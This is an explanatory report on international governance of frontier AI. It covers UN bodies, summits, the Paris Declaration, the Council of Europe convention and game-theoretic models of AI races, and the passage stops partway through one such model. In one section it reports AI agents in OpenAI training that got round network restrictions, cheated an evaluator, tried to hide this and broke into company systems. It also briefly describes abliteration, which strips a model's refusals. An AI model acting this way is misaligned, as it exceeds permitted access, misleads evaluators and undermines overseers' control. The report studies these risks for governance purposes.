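# Building a lasting international process for governing advanced AI, and why countries find it hard to agree

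## What is an international process for governing AI, and why is one proposed?

An international process for governing AI is a continuing series of meetings, assessments and decisions in which states try to agree on how companies and governments may build and use artificial intelligence. It may or may not produce a treaty. Most proposals aim at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The frontier models of 2023 would look weak today. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by spring 2026, according to the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. The UN General Assembly created this body of 40 experts (the UN Panel) in August 2025.

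Processes, treaties, institutions and non-binding commitments are different things. A process is an ongoing activity in which states meet repeatedly to look at evidence and try to reach decisions. The UN climate conferences, held almost every year since 1995, are a familiar example. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its member states in international law once it is in force, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An institution is a standing organisation with a mandate and staff, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. A non-binding commitment is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce, such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023.

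In practice, treaties and institutions overlap. The climate conferences rest on a treaty, and so does much of the nuclear inspectors' work. But an institution can also exist without a treaty, as the UN Panel does. The panel has a mandate and a timetable. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told member states at a briefing, according to the UN transcript, "It's not a summit. It's not a communiqué." The panel has no power to limit anything; it reports evidence and leaves the decisions to states.

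Several kinds of actor take part:

- Governments negotiate and sign agreements, and only they can turn one into law.
- UN bodies supply evidence and a meeting place: the experts of the UN Panel, who serve in their personal capacity, assess the evidence, and the UN Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is open to every member state, is where governments discuss it.
- AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, build the models and know the most about them.
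- Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models and study their risks.
- Scientists assess the dangers, and some of them meet across the divide between China and the West.
- Campaign groups press governments and companies for particular limits.

### The argument for acting across borders

The argument for an international process starts from the concentration of AI development in two countries. By the UN Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The concentration is even greater among frontier models, a narrower category than notable ones, with companies in these two countries developing almost all the leading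 general-purpose models. A few firms, which answer mainly to two governments, therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Other countries hold parts of the supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines and TSMC in East Asia makes the leading chips, each with 80% or more of its world market. That gives those places some leverage, but no direct say over what a company does with a finished model. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN Dialogue, said before it opened that the concentration "leaves other countries with a lot of questions".

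Some of the harms these models could cause would cross borders. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026, advanced models working on their own found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine with two malformed packets. The same software runs in many countries, so an attacker who used a model to find such flaws could threaten all of them. The developers withheld these models from the general public for that reason.

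The risk that AI will help people develop biological weapons is harder to judge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Those results do not show that the models would give such help, and the UN Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk. There is little dispute that an engineered disease, if someone made one, would spread across borders.

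Another risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps. The UN Panel examined the episode in September, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and noted that such failures can cross company and national borders. The incident demonstrates this only for companies. Extending it to countries is an inference, but a small one, since the same networks connect firms in different countries. The Panel did not estimate the probability of anything worse.

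A government can forbid its own companies to release a dangerous AI model, but this does not protect the country from one that a foreign company releases. The clearest example is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Once the parameters are published, nobody can recall them. A user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this happening nor stop it.

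A country that leads in AI can still achieve something alone. If three quarters of the computing power is in the United States, American restraint would probably slow frontier AI development everywhere for a while and give everyone some time to build defences. But that restraint could not last once developers elsewhere caught up, and the fear of that is a reason not to begin. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an analysis of whether cutting AI rules makes a country safer, cites a 2023 warning that states with less regulation might gain an edge and draw others into a race to the bottom.

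National rules alone therefore leave a gap. Companies that hold back risky models do so at risk thresholds they define themselves, with no standard evaluation and no outside check. Countries also classify AI risks differently, and their police forces have no standard procedure for working together on AI misuse. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the IAEA's international scale for rating nuclear events as a model for classifying risks, and the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which states share evidence on cybercrime, as a model for police cooperation. Filling the gap would not require the same law everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how catastrophic failures might unfold, calls only for attention to the gaps created when AI is developed and used across borders.

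This conclusion establishes that something is missing, but not that states would agree on a remedy or that the remedy would work.

### Why a process and not a single deal

AI would keep advancing while countries negotiated a treaty and after they signed it, which is the reason for proposing an ongoing process even though a single treaty would be simpler. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held through a three-year negotiation, leading systems could complete tasks between 35 and 500 times as long at the end as at the start. The trend may not hold, but even a much slower rate would quickly make a treaty outdated.

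The sources of AI progress also change. Bengio and colleagues found that gains come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power when answering. A rule that counted only the computation used in initial training would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

Evidence arrives late, which leaves governments with what both scientific bodies call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. An international process makes mistakes easier to correct, because states can adopt a provisional measure and revisit it, though the dilemma remains. The UN has begun to revisit AI regularly. The Panel's first report came out days before the first UN Dialogue, the brief on the OpenAI incident followed within months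 of the events, and the next annual report is to inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*.

The set of leading states may also change, though the evidence for this is weaker. Prominent early open-weight models, such as the Llama family and BLOOM, which an international consortium built in 2022, were followed by strong competition from the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Developers in Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea now have their own projects. None of this has yet reduced the two-country lead, as the count of 13 models from the rest of the world shows. But an agreement limited to today's leaders would depend on their keeping that lead for as long as the agreement lasts.

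The Cold War offers a precedent for starting slowly. In 1957, some thirty scientists from both sides met at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine Noema, credits the conferences that followed with influencing several arms treaties, beginning with the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It is difficult to separate the scientists' influence from everything else that brought the United States and the Soviet Union together. A group of Chinese and Western AI researchers who met in Venice in 2024 proposed a similarly gradual approach. An international body would start with a minimum, such as registering models and disclosing information about them, and later set standards for verification. The researchers added that states would have to go further in the long run.

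Existing forums, from the AI summits to the technical standards committees, do not yet amount to such a process. The UN Panel called each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and wrote that "more sustained processes are needed". It also named a UN-based platform as a promising host, though that view may deserve slightly less weight because the UN appointed the Panel.

### The objection from resilience

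The main objection to an international process is that the same effort would do more good at home, through national regulation and making societies more resilient. The best support for this objection comes from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The paper calls advanced AI transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but it argues that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

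Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals people intend) and non-proliferation (keeping it from people who would misuse it). They think resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence and should become central.

That argument is about where to direct defensive effort, not about treaties. But a sceptic of global rules could use it to argue that if dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, a limit that takes years to negotiate achieves little, while a patched computer is safer no matter who built the attacking model. For example, Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. In April 2026, after bringing in advanced models to look for bugs, it fixed 423.

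National institutions also matter for other harms. The UN Panel reports that employment among young American workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel treats the OpenAI incident as a technical mystery when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that it neglects corporate liability, a long-established remedy. National courts can apply that remedy without an international agreement.

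Much of this is right, and it may be nearly the whole answer for harms that begin and end inside one country. But harms can also cross borders, and resilience is unevenly spread. The places with the least of it have no authority over the companies whose models they are exposed to. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and the UN Panel judges the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse. The defensive successes of spring 2026 were uneven too. The companies gave their strongest bug-finding models to a select group of organisations, and everyone else had to rely on what that group chose to fix and share.

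Resilience also needs information from abroad because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, as the UN Panel observed in its September brief. Pooling incident reports is itself part of an international process. Borders also complicate liability, because a victim in one country must pursue a claim against a developer in another.

So the two approaches compete for money and attention more than they contradict each other. In its second brief, the Panel did not recommend one over the other. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel advised in November that countries can build narrower systems or adapt open models to local needs, but that frontier models still need effective guardrails before and during deployment.

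People still disagree about how much of the danger lies in harms that no society could withstand. Software can be patched after an attack, at some expense. A pandemic is much harder to recover from, so prevention at the source is worth far more against pandemics than against fraud or ordinary hacking. But the evidence on AI's contribution is also weakest for pandemics, so informed people can accept every fact above and still disagree about how much a global limit would be worth.

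## Which international forums deal with advanced AI in late 2026?

No forum has set a worldwide limit on frontier AI. Of the eight that matter most in December 2026, only the UN Security Council could impose one on every state, and any of its five permanent members could veto it. The others collect evidence, host discussions or gather voluntary promises, except for one treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it.

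| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Latest result | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | States that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Geneva, 2027 |
| UN Panel | 40 experts | Nothing; it assesses evidence | Preliminary report, July 2026, then short briefs | Annual report for the May 2027 Dialogue |
| UN Dialogue | All UN member states | Non-binding "common understandings" | Co-chairs' summary, 8 September 2026 | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
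| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Orders that bind all UN members | Debates in September and November 2026 | No fixed date; each month's president shapes the agenda |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | Voluntary promises | Text of 9 November 2026 | New signatures; a common evaluation framework |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | A voluntary code for companies | Code of conduct, 2023 | Further company reports |
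| Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members | Shared testing methods | Joint tests of models | More comparable evaluations |
| Council of Europe convention | Any eligible state that ratifies | Binding duties on human rights | Treaty text, open since September 2024 | Further ratifications |

### The summit series

The summit series began with a narrow subject, the risks of the most advanced models. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration. They also backed a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judged the report's interim version the biggest step yet towards a global understanding of those risks in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*.

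The narrow focus caused disagreement. Ireland's representative on the report's advisory panel dissented because the tone seemed too negative. Pouget and colleagues also expected trouble from countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, a group in which they included much of the world, including China and France.

Later hosts widened the agenda. In the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* of May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU made innovation and inclusion goals alongside safety. Companies also promised in Seoul to define risk thresholds for their own models. France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Switzerland is to host the next summit.

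More than fifty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement of 2025, according to a list kept by Canada's prime minister, but the United States and Britain did not. Their objections were nearly opposite. A British spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", The Standard reported, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits.

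Four meetings are too few to prove that summits gain signatures by giving up substance on safety. The hosts also had their own priorities, and India would probably have wanted to discuss access to AI regardless of how many countries signed.

The clearer weakness is that the series has no permanent staff and no mandate. Each host writes a new agenda, so nobody at New Delhi was responsible for checking whether the promises made in Seoul had been kept.

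### The UN Panel

General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set up the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, passed by consensus and covers only non-military AI. That consensus did not hold in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's experts, proposed by Secretary-General António Guterres, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against.

The states had already argued over how independent the experts should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology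 companies at a distance, but four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms.

The UN Panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. This process takes six or seven years per cycle. The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026, released its preliminary report on 1 July and presented it to the Dialogue five days later, with a warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Between annual reports, it can publish short thematic briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny.

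The UN built a fast panel of independent scientists, which is nearly the reverse of what Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They wanted two reports. The UN would produce a slow, broad one that governments would help write, because officials who have argued over every line find it harder to disown the result. Independent scientists outside the UN would produce a fast annual one on advanced AI alone. Bengio, who still leads the report that began at Bletchley, also co-chairs the UN panel.

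Governments therefore have two quick assessments by scientists, but none that they have approved themselves. For a technology that changes within months, speed is probably worth more than line-by-line approval. The drawback will become clear when the Panel reports something that a powerful government dislikes, because that government will have had no part in writing or approving the text. The United States also voted against the Panel's members.

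Oweke adds that the states could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not specify how the Panel should make its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such matters, including conflicts of interest.

### The UN Dialogue

The UN Dialogue has by far the widest reach of any forum. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

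The Dialogue has little power. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Geneva session ended without a negotiated text. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, which reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

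In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the written statements and found little common ground on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Japan's omission suggests that the split is not simply between democracies and other countries. The statements also contained little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security. The scholars saw the best chance of real commitments in access to the technology, which came up repeatedly and suits the UN's role in development.

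A second theme with wide support was the protection of children, as Joris de Mooij noted in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Dialogue's basic difficulty, according to de Mooij, is that including every country gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

The next session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as the new co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes their task as leading talks between governments that "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the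 UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. A common understanding is not binding, but this session will be a harder test than the one in Geneva because states would have to negotiate the wording, which they did not have to do there.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Security Council has the power that the Dialogue lacks. France used its Council presidency in September to convene a high-level meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. Bengio spoke, as did the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue).

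Bengio, a critic of the industry, and the three executives made overlapping requests. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and share a system for reporting them. Altman also asked for fast, accurate incident reporting, as well as common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new threats. Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other states of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, whose company an AI agent had attacked in July, suggested that companies should have to share the full record of what an agent did.

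They differed on how far governments should go beyond that. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI. Developers would then need permission first. Altman similarly said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, but he presented this as a duty of companies. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Delangue worried at least as much about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful AI, and wanted more open-source tools.

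The Council is unlikely to act on any of this soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States has a veto, so a binding resolution could pass only if Washington changed its position and China and Russia also consented. The meeting did put specific requests from the people who build AI on the record, and later texts can be compared with them.

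### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Two months later, Guterres tried another approach at a special summit on AI safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At its close, he called on states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, along with help for countries that could not put these into practice alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year.

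The next day Guterres took the request to the Security Council. He said he hoped states would use the Dialogue and the Panel "to build effective cooperation", by which he meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A Secretary-General can ask for negotiations but cannot start them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor may not take up the deadline. The timing is favourable, because both the New York Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact fall within the year. But the co-chairs' official task is to find common understandings on priorities, which is much less than a framework with independent oversight. Unless the General Assembly gives them a stronger mandate, they will probably have only a list of shared aims by the deadline.

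Participants at the Bridgetown summit also asked for things many smaller countries want from these talks, including stronger institutions in the global South and shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. Few small states could insist on that alone.

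### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is the most detailed recent text on frontier AI that both governments and companies have signed. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the discussion at the Élysée Palace, and many participants joined by video.

Official accounts differ on who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The text was still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs,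 Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. Macron told the Bridgetown summit on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, but the UN's account of his speech does not name them, so the Dutch page is the latest official list with names.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

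The signatories made three commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially those of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of loss of control. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format so that people can compare them. This would be an improvement, since companies now test their models in different ways. But the commitment covers only "non-sensitive findings", and the text does not settle who decides what is sensitive. Companies are most likely to withhold the results that matter most to other governments, such as how much a model helps someone develop a biological weapon.

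In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. This promise is only as strong as each country's rules, and signatories have no standards to comply with where a country has set or recognised none.

The developers' promises vary in strength. They commit without qualification to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, but they commit to support testing by independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and later "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that judges an outside test inappropriate, or that has never allowed one, could refuse it without breaking its word.

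They also commit to building mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. This is one of the better parts of the text, because the OpenAI agents described earlier broke out during training and testing. However, the commitment only covers operations "within their control", which excludes every copy of an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded. For those copies, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

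The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. Policymakers make a concrete promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories promise only to consider further cooperation on incident reporting, the issue on which Bengio and the executives came closest to unanimity in September. They recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

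The three commitments also omit licensing, which Bengio requested in September. Amodei requested verification that month, and the word appears once in the French and Dutch versions, in a list of areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out. None of the three commitments sets up a way for signatories to check on one another.

The text contains no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak. That description is fair, but it is less clear that a stricter text was possible, since companies can leave a voluntary declaration and several large ones had already stayed out. Macron has suggested adding pressure by making acceptance of the principles a condition for access to markets, though no signatory is bound to do that.

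### The G7, the testing network and the Council of Europe

Smaller groups have gone further on technical and legal detail. The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects reports from companies that choose to describe how they follow it.

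The network of government AI institutes grew out of the Seoul summit, where leaders praised the new public bodies for AI safety and called for scientific coordination (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the network's ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

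The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the summits have from their titles, but the change may matter less for the network because its members run joint tests of models to see whether teams in different countries get the same results. An international rule that depended on evaluations would need this work. The Paris Declaration gives the network a part in making results more comparable. China, the second-largest developer of frontier AI, is not a founding member, so the network's methods may carry little weight there.

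The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the only binding text, the Framework Convention on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members, and it binds only those that have ratified. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, and no later government has to ratify.

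Parties to the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limit on the capabilities of frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other measures" towards the same end. The convention would have little effect on a frontier company that trains a dangerous model but has not released it.

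### Do overlapping forums help?

Forums that include everyone move slowly and faster ones leave people out, which is the main reason Pouget and colleagues gave for having several. They were writing about scientific assessments, where rigour requires published research but companies hold the newest facts, and the reasoning also applies to diplomacy. The Dialogue can hear from 111 newcomers but could not compare the test results of ten institutes, and those institutes could not represent the newcomers.

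There is some evidence that ideas move between forums. The Paris Declaration cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Security Council meeting as groundwork, and relies on the institutes' network for methods. Incident reporting came up in the Security Council in September, in Paris on 9 November and in Bridgetown two weeks later. But the idea was vaguer in Paris than in the Security Council, so the repetition may show only that everybody likes an idea that hasn't yet required them to give anything up.

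The opposing claim is that having several forums lets states pick the weakest. The American record fits this claim, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but stayed out of both Paris texts and voted against the Panel's appointment. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump also brought executives together in September to sign a domestic agreement that rests mainly on self-regulation, which gives American companies another undemanding option. But a government that rejects global oversight on principle would also refuse a single strong forum, so the number of forums may explain very little about American choices.

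Britain's record suggests the opposite. It rejected the 2025 Paris statement partly because the statement had too little on security, and by 10 November 2026 it was listed as endorsing a text with much more on that subject.

On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration, which cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as part of its groundwork. This looks more like ordinary competition to host than a search for weak rules, but it still splits the signatures between two documents.

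So far, no forum is strong enough for governments to do serious harm by choosing a weaker one, because nearly everything on offer is voluntary. That would change if one forum adopted a binding limit, because a reluctant government could then point to its signature on a weaker agreement as proof of good faith.

Overlap is already causing other problems. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, fight over AI mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. Small foreign ministries also have to choose among meetings in Geneva, New York, Paris and the next summit's host city. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them, and every additional forum makes that somewhat worse.

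Overlap between forums seems useful for gathering evidence and developing tests, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. It is much less useful for setting limits, which only work if they are the same for all the main developers. The present forums, though numerous, have not set such limits. Neither the United States nor China has signed the Paris Declaration, and the Hiroshima process and the institutes' network do not include China. The summits and the UN include both countries but have produced only general language.

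Britain may try to fill that gap in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI would be central to the group's discussions and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. The G20 also works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block such standards.

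## Why do countries fail to agree even when they share the danger?

Two states can fear the same disaster and prefer that nobody risk it, yet both still risk it, because each decides for itself and what it gains by holding back depends on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps distinguish cases where agreement is hopeless without some outside change from cases where the states only need to trust each other.

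### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to limit their most advanced AI or to race. The numbers here are illustrative. If both limit their AI, each gets a benefit of 6 and there is no chance of disaster. If only one races, it gets 10, the other gets 2, and the chance of disaster is 30%. If both race, neither gains a lead, so each gets 5, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A disaster reduces each state's benefit by L, no matter who caused it.

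A state's payoff is its benefit minus the chance of disaster times L. With L = 10, for example, a state that races alone gets 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.

| Cost of disaster (L) | Both limit | I race, the other limits | I limit, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
| 40 | 6 | −2 | −10 | −11 |

At L = 10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other limits, and 1 instead of −1 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 6 by limiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state has misunderstood anything, and a mutual promise to limit would not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it.

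At L = 20, a state does better by limiting if the other limits (6 against 4) but better by racing if the other races (−3 against −4). This is an assurance game, in which each side limits if it is sure enough that the other will. At L = 20, limiting has the higher expected payoff if a state thinks the chance that the other will limit is more than one in three. At L = 15, that chance must be more than three in four.

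At L = 40, limiting is a country's better choice whatever its rival does, even if the rival races. In this example, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when L passes about 13, and when L passes 30, a country no longer needs assurance that its rival will also limit.

States in a prisoner's dilemma have to change the payoffs by penalizing racing or rewarding restraint, while states in an assurance game mainly need good evidence of each other's intentions.

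The result at L = 40 assumes that one state's restraint lowers the risk from 40% to 30% even while the other races. If the risk were 40% whenever anybody raced, a state facing a racing rival would gain no safety by limiting and would give up 3 in benefits, so it would race however large L was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which players race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) regardless of the size of the catastrophe. Whether fear alone can stop a race therefore depends partly on how much safer a country becomes by slowing down while its rivals race.

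### When the states disagree about the danger

So far both states have used the same L. Suppose instead that the first believes L is 20 and the second believes it is 10. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, despite being more worried, because by its own estimate it gets −3 from racing and −4 from holding back.

If the first state believes L is 40, it limits anyway, and the second takes the lead. The second thinks it has gained 7, while the first thinks its own payoff is −10. But a very worried state can also lead the other to limit. If the second state estimates L at 20 and knows that the first will limit regardless, it will limit too.

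Two governments with the same estimate can still fail to agree if neither knows the other's estimate. If both believe L is 20 but each suspects the other believes it is 10, they will race.

This is probably the best argument for a joint scientific assessment like the UN Panel's. If both governments accept it, each learns something about the danger and about what the other believes. But a shared estimate can prevent a race only if it is high enough. If scientists persuaded both governments that L was 10, both would still race.

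*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the perceived cost is rising. Its evidence includes open letters from AI researchers and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work) until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is weak evidence for the game itself, which depends on what two governments believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

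### The race to the precipice

States and companies also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

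Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that succeeds is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for the losing team.

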